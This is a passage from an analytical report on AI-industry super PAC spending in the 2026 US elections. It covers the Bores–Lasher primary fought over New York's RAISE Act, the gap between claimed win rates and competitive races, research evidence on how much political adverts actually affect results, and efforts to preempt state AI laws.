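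The absence of AI from the adverts is most striking in another North Carolina district, where residents were already arguing over a proposed data centre. Representative Valerie Foushee, who sat on a House task force on AI, said she did not personally support the project but trusted local officials to decide. Her challenger in the Democratic primary, Nida Allam, wanted a moratorium on data centres. Public First's network spent more than $1.6 million on Foushee's behalf, and its advert presented her as a progressive who would fight immigration raids and hold Trump to account. Justice Democrats, a progressive group that supported Allam, ran an advert criticising Foushee for accepting the AI industry's help.

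### Why groups formed around AI avoided the subject

Brad Carson of Public First explained the adverts' choice of topics to NBC News by saying that AI is not the main concern on election day for many voters, but that they do worry about the cost of living, corruption and an economy that favours technology billionaires. He called those concerns inseparable from AI. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said the group picks the most "pro-innovation" candidates using a questionnaire and a review of their records. Hunt did not say why the adverts leave this out, but described the AI debate as "still in its infancy" and expected it to mature as people learned more.

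Political groups have long run adverts that don't mention the issue they want to influence. Fairshake did this on cryptocurrency, and other groups have done it on Israel and the environment. A sponsor that wants a favourable vote on preemption in 2027 gains nothing by explaining preemption to voters who are thinking about rent.

AI is unpopular, so an advert that praised a candidate for welcoming it would probably lose votes. This gives Leading the Future a further reason not to run such adverts. In a New York Times/Siena poll from May 2026, cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 16% of registered voters called AI mostly good and 35% called it mostly bad. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cites a Heatmap News poll in which Americans opposed data centres by 71% to 21%.

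This does not explain the behaviour of Public First, whose call for stronger safeguards ought to appeal to a distrustful public. Carson's point about priorities fits better. Public First's super PACs may also have feared that voters would object to any money from the AI industry, whatever the donors wanted. According to Bot Mutiny, Data for Progress polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, and about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped the candidate. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher rules, commissioned the poll, and people often tell pollsters that a fact would change their vote when it would not. Still, Foushee's experience suggests that opponents also thought AI-industry support could hurt a candidate.

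Candidates raised the subject more readily than the networks did. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran paid messages about holding technology companies to account. Some estimates put the cost at $60 million. It had found only two adverts that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The group wants Democrats to campaign on the issue, and its count covers much more than AI, including attacks on Jeff Bezos and on tax breaks for Meta. But one of its examples is directly relevant to the networks' caution. In North Carolina, Democrats ran an advert attacking Buckhout for having the support of an AI super PAC, even though that support had gone towards promoting her uncontroversial biography.

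### What a voter could learn from an advert

These adverts named the committees that paid for them, so they were not astroturfing, but they concealed the reason for the spending. Ryan Cooper of The American Prospect, quoted by Common Dreams, was harsher about such groups, predicting that "any messaging the PAC produces will almost certainly be dishonest" because they attack opponents on pretexts. That goes too far as a general rule, since Bean and Jackson did vote for the Affordable Care Act, and a voter who cares about health insurance learns something true from hearing it.

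The adverts were a poor guide to AI policy. Gober and De La Cruz were both Texas Republicans, but they were supported by different AI networks that want opposite things from Congress. A viewer could not have told from a biographical video which candidate had satisfied the opponents of state AI laws and which had satisfied their defenders. The committees' names did not help either, since "American Mission" and "Defending Our Values" could belong to almost any Republican group.

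A voter who wanted to know more had to find out which network the committee belonged to and then check the candidate's record on AI. The voter would have learned more from the candidate's answers to Leading the Future's questionnaire than from any of the adverts. The networks' nonprofits did advertise on AI policy. Public First Action, for example, praised Josh Gottheimer's support for safeguards, but a viewer would have had to connect that organisation with a super PAC of a different name.

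### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

In the race for New York's 12th congressional district, both networks concentrated on one candidate, Alex Bores. He was a member of the New York State Assembly and a former data scientist at Palantir. Bores wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and sponsored it in the Assembly, while Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the state Senate.

The Act requires companies that develop the most powerful AI models to publish how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophic harm. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred. The Act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

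The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways, such as with a biological weapon. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million by 90%, and brought the text close to California's SB 53, although New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

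| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Companies must write and publish them | Companies must write and publish them |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m |
| Oversight office | None | In the Department of Financial Services |

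The final Act is therefore mainly a disclosure law. It does not stop companies from building or releasing anything, and people can support it without expecting human extinction. Its author still became the AI industry's chief target.

Leading the Future began its attack adverts against Bores in December 2025. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* quotes an earlier Washington Post report that the group aimed, in the newspaper's words, "to quash a philosophical debate that has divided the tech industry" over the risk of AI overpowering humanity. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future told the Associated Press it supports AI regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead.

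### The case against Bores and the case for him

The district is in Manhattan and votes overwhelmingly Democratic, so the party's primary on 23 June 2026 would in effect choose the district's next member of Congress. Only registered Democrats could vote in it. Jerry Nadler, who had represented the area for decades, was retiring, and many candidates ran to succeed him. Besides Bores, the better-known ones included Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly; Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy; George Conway, a former Republican lawyer and prominent critic of Trump; and Nina Schwalbe, a public health researcher.

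Think Big attacked Bores over immigration. Palantir works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, and in one digital advert a narrator says, "It's black and white: Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE". The wording suggests that Bores owned or still worked for Palantir, but he had left during Trump's first term and says he did so because of its work for ICE. The attack was also odd because Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, supported the network behind the advert, and several of its other major donors had given heavily to Trump.

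Jobs and Democracy, the Democratic arm of the Public First network, replied with a similar advert. "Right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat", its narrator says, adding that they pay for hate and support ICE raids. The advert says they have singled out Bores because he is the only candidate who has stood up to them before. This is closer to Think Big's actual reason for spending, but the passage omits what Bores had stood up to them about, and that much of the known money behind the reply came from people who work at AI companies.

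A voter who watched both adverts could have concluded that the argument was about deportations. But The New York Times called the race an "AI Proxy Fight" and The Wall Street Journal called it "a Bitter AI War", according to Nichols (2026) in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*.

Lasher won the primary, as CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* projected, and took the seat in November. Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million to keep out his rival, who wrote the RAISE Act, but the two men differed little on AI. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Lasher had co-sponsored the act and supported a moratorium on building data centres.

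### How much the two sides spent

Published totals for the race range from $21.3 million to $27 million, largely because they count different groups. In February, NBC News reported that Think Big had spent more than $1.5 million against Bores. By 17 June that figure had reached $7.6 million, according to Brown and colleagues, while groups they describe as partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting him. Anthropic says its own donations may not be used for election work. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million.

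A later tally put the spending at about $8.1 million against Bores and $15 million for him, or $23.1 million in all. Sledge, who counts only the two networks, gives $21.3 million. Hashmag.gr's Greek-language article *Ο πόλεμος μεσολάβησης των 27 εκατομμυρίων δολαρίων για τον Άλεξ Μπόρες* gives the highest figure, and its headline describes a $27 million proxy war that ended in a draw.

| Account | Against Bores | For Bores | Total | What it seems to cover |
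|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 17 June | $7.6m | Over $10m | Over $17.6m | The two networks, six days before the vote |
| Sledge, October | Not split | Not split | $21.3m | The two networks |
| Later tally | About $8.1m | About $15m | About $23.1m | Probably the two networks and some other supporters |
| hashmag.gr, 24 June | Not split | Not split | $27m | Unclear |

The accounts agree closely about the money spent against Bores. If that was about $8.1 million, Sledge's total leaves $13.2 million from the Public First network for Bores. This is $1.8 million less than the $15 million figure, and Larsen's pledge would more than cover the difference. That is the most likely explanation, though only a list of every payment could confirm it. The $27 million figure is harder to explain. Adding Larsen's full $3.5 million to the $23.1 million gives $26.6 million, which is close, but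 this would count some of his money twice if the $15 million already includes it.

By coincidence, $21.3 million is also the amount Think Big paid one Delaware company, Lantern Production Consultants, for its work in all races. The two figures measure different things.

On any of these counts, far more AI money went to supporting Bores than to opposing him. A headline about the industry spending millions against a lone legislator describes the early months of the race much more accurately than the end.

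### Did the money defeat him?

Some people say Bores lost because of the attacks, others say the attacks made him and his cause better known, and others say the money made little difference either way.

The narrow margin is the best argument that the attacks worked. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores came "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". In a race that close, $8 million of hostile advertising would not have needed to persuade many people to change the result. Bores really had worked at Palantir, and voters in a Democratic primary had good reason to dislike ICE.

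But this wrongly assumes that everything else would have been the same if Think Big had stayed out of the race. Public First's founders set up their network to counter Leading the Future, and the Jobs and Democracy advert was a reply to the attacks. Without Think Big's campaign, Bores would probably have had much less than $13 million of outside help and fewer articles about him in the national press, and he might have lost by more.

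Calvin draws that conclusion, telling Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him close to winning. By mid-June, Nichols described Bores and Lasher as the front-runners. Bot Mutiny, citing Sledge's article, quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Both men have reasons to see it that way. Calvin wants other politicians to take up AI safety without fear, and Bores may prefer to believe that his defeat helped a cause. His rise in the polls may also have had other causes. Little-known candidates in a crowded open contest often start in single digits, and some rise as voters begin to pay attention. By the end, a large advertising campaign was also supporting Bores.

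Calvin also argued that Leading the Future did not celebrate the defeat because it knew it was not responsible. When Axios asked about the result, Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". That response is consistent with Calvin's view, but equally consistent with the group thinking it had succeeded and seeing no advantage in boasting, particularly when the winner had co-sponsored the same law.

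One argument that the money mattered little is that Lasher already had strong local support. He had worked for both Nadler and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, and was endorsed by both, as well as by many influential Democratic clubs in the district. Candidates who win low-turnout primaries usually have this kind of backing. Mayor Zohran Mamdani also stayed out of the race, according to Strauss's *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (2026). NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) reports that he endorsed candidates in three other House primaries that day and all three won. The two networks' spending may also have cancelled out. And since both leading candidates supported the RAISE Act, the result can hardly be read as a verdict on AI regulation.

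On the available facts, the claim that Leading the Future's money beat Bores is the hardest to sustain, because his side spent more and Lasher was a strong candidate. It is more plausible that the fight made Bores better known, since few State Assembly or House candidates receive so much national coverage. It could have done so without making AI regulation more popular, since viewers learned nothing about the RAISE Act from the adverts about ICE.

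Leading the Future may not have needed to win. Bores complained during the campaign that the spending would deter other state legislators and members of Congress from trying to regulate AI. If deterrence was the purpose, Lasher's views did not matter. The way to judge whether the spending worked would be to look at how politicians elsewhere behaved.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

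Polls from before and after each wave of advertising would help most. Besides voting intention, they would need to measure how many Democrats in the district had heard of Bores, how many liked him, and how much they cared about AI.

| Explanation | What the polls should show |
|---|---|
| The attacks beat Bores | Unfavourable views of him rise after Think Big's adverts, most of all among people who remember the claim about ICE |
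| The attacks made Bores better known | Recognition and support rise soon after the attacks begin, before much money arrives on his side |
| The attacks made AI regulation better known | More voters name AI as an important issue or can say what the RAISE Act does |
| The money mattered little | Support moves with endorsements and debates, and hardly differs between people who saw many adverts and people who saw few |

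Think Big's attacks started in December 2025, and Public First Action had given its super PACs only $50,000 before the middle of February, so the attacks ran for roughly two months with little paid opposition. A rise in Bores's support during that period would favour Calvin's account, and a fall would favour the view that the attacks hurt him. Later polls are much harder to interpret because both sides were advertising at once. Calvin's remark covers only Bores's start in single digits and the close finish, which could fit any of the explanations.

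Comparing voters who were sent adverts with voters who were not would give even stronger evidence. A television advert reaches all of Manhattan, but leaflets and streaming adverts go to selected households. If a sponsor had left out some households at random, the difference in how the two groups voted or answered a survey would directly measure the adverts' effect. Interviews with Lasher's supporters could show whether they had considered Bores, what put them off him, and whether they knew that the two men agreed about the RAISE Act.

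The networks most likely have such data. Tech Oversight Project points out that campaigns normally poll voters and test their messages before spending heavily on an advert. Think Big's research from the winter of 2025–26 might show why it chose deportations as the issue for attacking someone who wrote an AI law.

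## Did the money win elections or change laws?

Alex Bores's race drew more AI money than any other congressional race in 2026, but the networks also spent in dozens of others. The candidates Leading the Future backed won in safe seats and lost nearly all the close races. The Democrats Public First backed won, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. Leading the Future was founded to win a national law overriding state AI rules, which it has not yet done.

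### Where the money went

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which takes the figure from Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses Transformer's tracker and reports $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from supporters of strict regulation and $27.9 million from opponents. The trackers' figures differ most for Leading the Future, to which White attributes $37.6 million. Supporters of regulation outspent opponents by more than half in Gage's figures, but the two sides spent roughly the same amount in White's.

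Neither total includes state elections. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) found super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate in those elections. WYSU (2026) reported that Leading the Future also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor of Florida.

Most of the congressional money went to primaries. Sledge counted $50.7 million from the two main networks, 42% of it spent on Bores. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the networks were avoiding these races because they had realised how unpopular AI had become. The networks may also have favoured primaries because in many districts the primary effectively decides who wins the seat, and a few hundred thousand dollars has more effect there.

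The final share in contested races was probably higher, because Leading the Future made its largest general election investment late. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to Stan. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Other counts are lower. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives nearly $4.1 million, including money for Graham's primary runoff, and Gage found $3.2 million in election filings by 6 November. Late reports may explain much of the difference.

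Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its candidates lost in Montana's 1st district, where its Republican arm spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint, and in North Carolina's 1st, where it had supported Laurie Buckhout.

Public First's record differed by party. Gage lists four Democrats who won with the network's support: Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. Of the five Republicans on the list, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. In Florida's 25th district, the networks' choices went against the usual partisan stereotype. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Scott Singer, the Republican Public First supported.

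Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mainly attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry. All the candidates they targeted in the general election lost. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group friendly to AI companies, spent $810,000 supporting Susan Collins in Maine, about $1 million supporting Mike Rogers in Michigan and $171,000 supporting Ashley Hinson in Iowa. All three lost their Senate races.

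### Claims of success, and Altman's verdict

On election day, Axios' *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026) predicted that the AI factions would be quick to claim victories and explain away losses. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and its co-founder Brad Carson said, "We showed our might." Neither statement mentions the defeats of Singer and three other Republicans whom Public First had supported.

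Leading the Future claimed a string of wins in the spring primaries, Fox News reported. After November, it instead said that it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares". It ended the campaign with just over $20 million, so it can afford to continue.

Stan reports that in October, before the general election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. The remark carries some weight because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of Leading the Future's largest donors. But it also suited OpenAI, which had spent months distancing itself from the network, and it does not measure the adverts' effect.

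Some outsiders had reached a similar view earlier. Piper (2026) argued in June, in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, that the cryptocurrency industry's method does not work for AI. The article appeared the day before Bores lost his primary, a result that counts against its argument if success means winning races.

### Why a 91% success rate means little

A political group can achieve almost any win rate it likes by choosing which races to enter. Suppose a super PAC supports 20 candidates who are certain to win and one in a close race. If that one loses, the group can still advertise a 95% win rate, even though it lost the only race it could have changed.

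A spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto group that Leading the Future took as its model, told an industry newsletter that the group had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races, or roughly 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how competitive they were.

| Fairshake's races | Contests | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
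| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| All of White's count | 92 | 84 | 91% |

White and the spokesman give almost the same overall win rate but disagree about what it means. Fairshake's side was expected to win four-fifths of the contests. It won one of four competitive general election races, which leaves nine wins in 14 competitive primaries and runoffs if the 18 contests include both stages. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent supported the losing side. White argues that small gifts to likely winners reward loyalty to the industry as well as improving the statistics. Such gifts may earn a legislator's gratitude, but they don't change who wins a safe seat.

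The same calculation is harder for the AI networks, because so few of their general election races were competitive.

| Group | Contests | Wins for its side | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, three competitive general election races | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| The same, adding Florida's 25th district | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Public First, Democrats named by Gage | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Public First, Republicans named by Gage | 5 | 1 | 20% |
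| Public First, both parties | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Guardrails Alliance | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Tomorrow Together | 6 | 6 | 100% |

These rates depend on how a few races are counted. Gage says Leading the Future lost every competitive general election race it entered, but treats Moskowitz's win separately from those in safe seats, which suggests that race may have been competitive. Buckhout may not belong in the count, because White records the network's $509,000 as spending on her primary, which she won. The two attack groups' 11 successes involve only ten candidates, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Public First's nine contests include Wiener's in San Francisco, which no Republican was likely to win.

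The definition of a safe seat matters too. White's *Election results* counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning to one party, and treats races rated "likely" or "solid" as having a favourite. Ratings change during a campaign. When Leading the Future announced its support for Flint before the Montana primary, Fox News described the district as reliably Republican. White lists the November race as competitive, and Flint lost it.

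Counting dollars instead of races gives less weight to small gifts to candidates who were sure to win, but it lets a single expensive race dominate the result. White found on the day after the election that crypto and AI super PACs had put $74.7 million on the losing side of the competitive races called so far and $28.3 million on the winning side. More than $64 million of the losses came from crypto's failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, and those donors were not concerned with AI regulation in that race. The combined figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the AI networks did. They also mix groups with opposite aims. Public First's success in Colorado, for example, was not a success for Leading the Future.

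### Why results do not show cause

Even a perfect record in close races would not prove that adverts decided them. Measuring the effect of the spending would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without it, which nobody can observe because each election happens only once.

The most obvious rival explanation is the national swing to the Democrats, who won control of Congress as more than 40 House seats changed from Republican to Democratic. Nine of the ten candidates attacked by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the swing. Public First's results also suggest that party mattered. All four Democrats it backed won, but only one of the five Republicans did, although the same network supported both groups and their positions on AI policy satisfied the same people.

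Sherrod Brown's last two elections show why it is hard to attribute results to spending. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $40 million against Brown, who lost, and it claimed credit for the defeat. In 2026 crypto groups spent $64 million and Brown won. If money had been the main cause, the larger sum should have hurt Brown more. A simpler explanation is that Brown lost in a good year for Republicans and won in a good year for Democrats, though the adverts may have shifted the margin both times.

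*'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that other big spenders lost too. Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas, and two billionaires, Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, lost their own races. The defeats of rich donors' Republican candidates in 2026 can be explained without a theory specific to AI, though AI may have contributed to the wave. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in important races, and voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But voters can oppose a data centre without objecting to a super PAC's adverts, and a defeat like Graham's could reflect either kind of hostility, or neither.

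A group's choice of races can make its spending look more or less effective than it was. A group that gives to favourites will appear more effective than it is, while one that spends most on candidates in trouble will appear useless or even harmful, because those candidates are the most likely to lose. The same problem arises in primaries. President Trump had endorsed two of the three Republicans, including Flint, whom Leading the Future announced it would support in the spring, and Republican primary voters usually follow Trump's endorsement. Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 airing an advert for Chris Gober. The Texas Tribune wrote that the advert helped Gober win the nomination, which is plausible, but his win doesn't show whether it did.

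### What experiments show about campaign adverts

Political scientists have tried to avoid these problems by assigning adverts at random, or by finding places where otherwise similar voters saw different amounts of advertising. They mostly find small effects, though the effects are larger when voters know little about the candidates.

Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran the largest test of individual adverts from a single campaign in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020). During the 2016 presidential race they showed 49 adverts to about 34,000 people in 59 experiments, with some participants seeing an unrelated advert for comparison. On average, an advert moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intention by 0.7 percentage points. Effects were about as small for attack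 adverts as for positive ones, and in the primaries as in the general election.

An effect of 0.7 points would change the margin in a two-candidate race by 1.4 points if every voter saw the advert, the effect lasted until election day and the other side did not respond. Those conditions are rarely all met. The experiments also measured opinion soon after people had watched the adverts, in a presidential race where nearly everyone already had a view.

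*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), by Alan Gerber and colleagues, reports an experiment run with Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign in Texas. The campaign let the researchers randomise when and how heavily its television adverts ran in different parts of the state. A heavy week of advertising raised Perry's support by roughly five percentage points, but most of the gain had gone a week or so later. This gives super PACs a reason to save money for the final days. It is also a reason to doubt that adverts from the previous winter decided a June primary.

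In *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018), Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti used a different method, comparing neighbouring American counties in different television markets during presidential elections. People on either side of a market boundary may see very different amounts of political advertising for reasons unrelated to their own politics. Where one party's advertising advantage was larger by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between places), its lead in the vote was about half a percentage point larger. Total turnout hardly changed.

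Advertising seems to have more effect in races for lower offices. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw examined elections from 2000 to 2018 in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), and found much larger effects in contests for Congress and state office than in presidential ones. Few voters have a firm opinion of a House candidate, so adverts have more room to shape their views.

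Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combined 49 field experiments and reached the most sceptical result: its best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact in a general election was zero. Most of the experiments tested doorstep visits, telephone calls and letters, so the result applies less directly to television and online video. Persuasion did sometimes work in primaries, where voters cannot use party as a guide. Coppock and colleagues, by contrast, found effects as small in primaries as in general elections, though they studied presidential primaries with famous candidates.

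If Kalla and Broockman are right about primaries, the AI networks were sensible to spend most of their money on them. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Senate race in South Carolina, the kind of contest in which adverts are least likely to sway voters because nearly everyone votes by party. Its spending on little-known candidates in open House primaries was more likely to sway them.

Large groups may also have an advantage that averages conceal, because they can pay to test many versions of an advert and then show the best one widely. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues analysed 146 advertising experiments by American campaigns. Some adverts persuaded noticeably better than others, and theories about good advertising did not reliably predict which ones. Both AI networks had enough money for this kind of testing.

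None of these studies concerns AI super PACs, and applying their averages to a particular race involves guesswork. But they do make large claims improbable. A few million dollars could tip a close House primary, but could not cause or prevent a shift of more than 40 seats. Axios judged in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone, and the November results give little reason to revise that judgment.

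### The attempts to override state laws

Congress had refused preemption before Leading the Future existed. In May 2025 the House put its ten-year moratorium in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most others need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Everything in a budget bill must affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who led the effort, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money for the states.

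Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, feared that the moratorium on state AI laws would undo her state's protections for musicians and children. She and Senator Ted Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exemptions, but she abandoned the deal a day later. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because the moratorium was going to fail once the compromise had collapsed, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

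Supporters tried again that autumn. House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill but gave up in early December when members of both parties objected. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot repeal a state statute, so the order works indirectly. It created a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. It also called for a proposal to Congress.

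The White House published that proposal in March 2026. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens but leave states some powers, including the power to protect children. Leading the Future was still campaigning for a national law in November.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the House budget bill | The Senate removes it, 99 to 1, on 1 July |
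| June 2025 | Five-year compromise between Cruz and Blackburn | Blackburn withdraws |
| November–December 2025 | Addition to the annual defence bill | House leaders drop the idea |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Threatens lawsuits and loss of funds; state laws remain on the books |
| March 2026 | White House proposal for a federal law | Still a campaign demand at the midterms |

States continued to pass AI laws in 2025. In June, Republican-controlled Texas passed a law that, among other things, forbids AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or crime. Illinois restricted the use of AI in therapy in August. California enacted SB 53 in September and a law on companion chatbots in October, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December.

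By then the two sides had formed. In March 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House to exempt companies from state rules if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government, and Andreessen Horowitz wanted Congress rather than the states to regulate AI models. In government, Cruz, David Sacks and the House leadership worked for preemption. Forty state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it too blunt an instrument in a newspaper article. The networks that emerged later continued this dispute, though both say they favour some guardrails and want to protect children online.

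The timing limits how much can be credited to election money. Leading the Future started eight weeks after the Senate rejected preemption, and that defeat may well have prompted its creation. Preemption failed again in December 2025, after the network had formed. The executive order gave the network part of what it wanted, but Sacks and others in the White House had already sought preemption for months and did not need to be persuaded.

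After the midterms, a law on the industry's terms looked less likely. The outgoing Congress sits until 3 January 2027, and after that a bill would need Democratic votes in both chambers. Some Republicans had begun to see the issue as a liability. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Spicer (2026), a former press secretary to President Trump, urged the party to write Trump's AI accord into law to win back ground on AI safety by 2028. The proposed federal safety law might or might not preempt state laws.

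### Did the threat of spending deter legislators?

One aim of the industry groups is to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). Before the Bores primary, White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, and that a major purpose of the super PACs was to send a message to other candidates.

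The main precedent is crypto. After the 2024 elections Brian Armstrong, the head of the exchange Coinbase, boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". In June 2025 the Senate voted 68 to 30 to pass the GENIUS Act, which gave the industry the legal framework it wanted for stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar). Eighteen Democrats voted in favour, including Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, each of whom Fairshake had spent about $10 million to support. These Democrats may have feared the industry's spending, but gratitude, sincere agreement or a wish to regulate a market that was growing anyway would explain their votes equally well.

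For AI, the direct evidence is mostly statements by the spending's targets and critics. Bores complained that the spending would frighten other legislators, but it plainly had not silenced him. An admission from a legislator who dropped a bill out of fear would be much stronger evidence, but such admissions are rare because few politicians want to say that a donor scared them. Bills that were weakened, delayed or abandoned provide an indirect test.

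| Bill | What happened | AI super PACs at the time | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Neither network existed | Company lobbying; objections from California members of Congress |
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Legislators postponed it in August 2025, from February to June 2026 | Leading the Future launched that month | Business opposition; the governor's own doubts; the cost of compliance |
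| New York's RAISE Act | Governor Kathy Hochul obtained weaker terms in December 2025 | Leading the Future had begun attacking Bores | Company lobbying; Trump's order; California's law as a model |
| Utah's HB 286, a transparency bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia | It failed in the 2026 session | Both networks were active nationally | The White House told legislators it opposed the bill |

In California and Colorado, the timing rules out, or nearly rules out, the super PAC networks as the cause, because legislators and governors were softening AI bills under ordinary lobbying before anyone threatened them with a super PAC. In Utah, the pressure was the president's displeasure, which a Republican legislator has more reason to fear than most political advertisers. Only New York fits well with the claim that the threat of super PAC spending deterred politicians. Even there, the legislature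 had passed the strict version of the bill two months before Leading the Future existed, and the network was not attacking the governor who weakened it.

Money can also influence lawmakers without frightening them. Kalla and Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its members, randomly describing the attendees as either donors or constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when told the attendees were donors. Access doesn't guarantee votes, but a network that supports dozens of likely winners is buying a good deal of it. This may explain why Leading the Future favors safe seats better than a wish to improve its win rate does.

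However, several politicians who had campaigned for AI regulation won their races. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's AI Act, both won seats in Congress. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, had called AI the most important issue of the election and proposed a federal agency to regulate it and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios reported before the vote that candidates could no longer get by with "half-baked AI agendas", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that politicians were too frightened to discuss AI.

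These people chose to speak, however, and any deterrence would be found among those who didn't. A state legislator with no national profile might see the $8 million spent against Bores and decide to work on something else, leaving no record of why. One could look for signs of this by comparing how many AI bills legislators introduced before and after August 2025, and whether those planning to run for Congress became more cautious than their colleagues. A drop only among those planning to run would be good evidence of fear.

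Any deterrent presumably weakened in November, when the results made the threat less credible. White argues that lawmakers have far less reason to fear Fairshake now that Brown is back in the Senate. Leading the Future has the same problem, with $20 million left and defeats in its most prominent close races. But Bores wrote an AI law and lost, which may still deter cautious legislators, whether or not the adverts caused his defeat.

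## Who was paid to speak for the industry without saying so?

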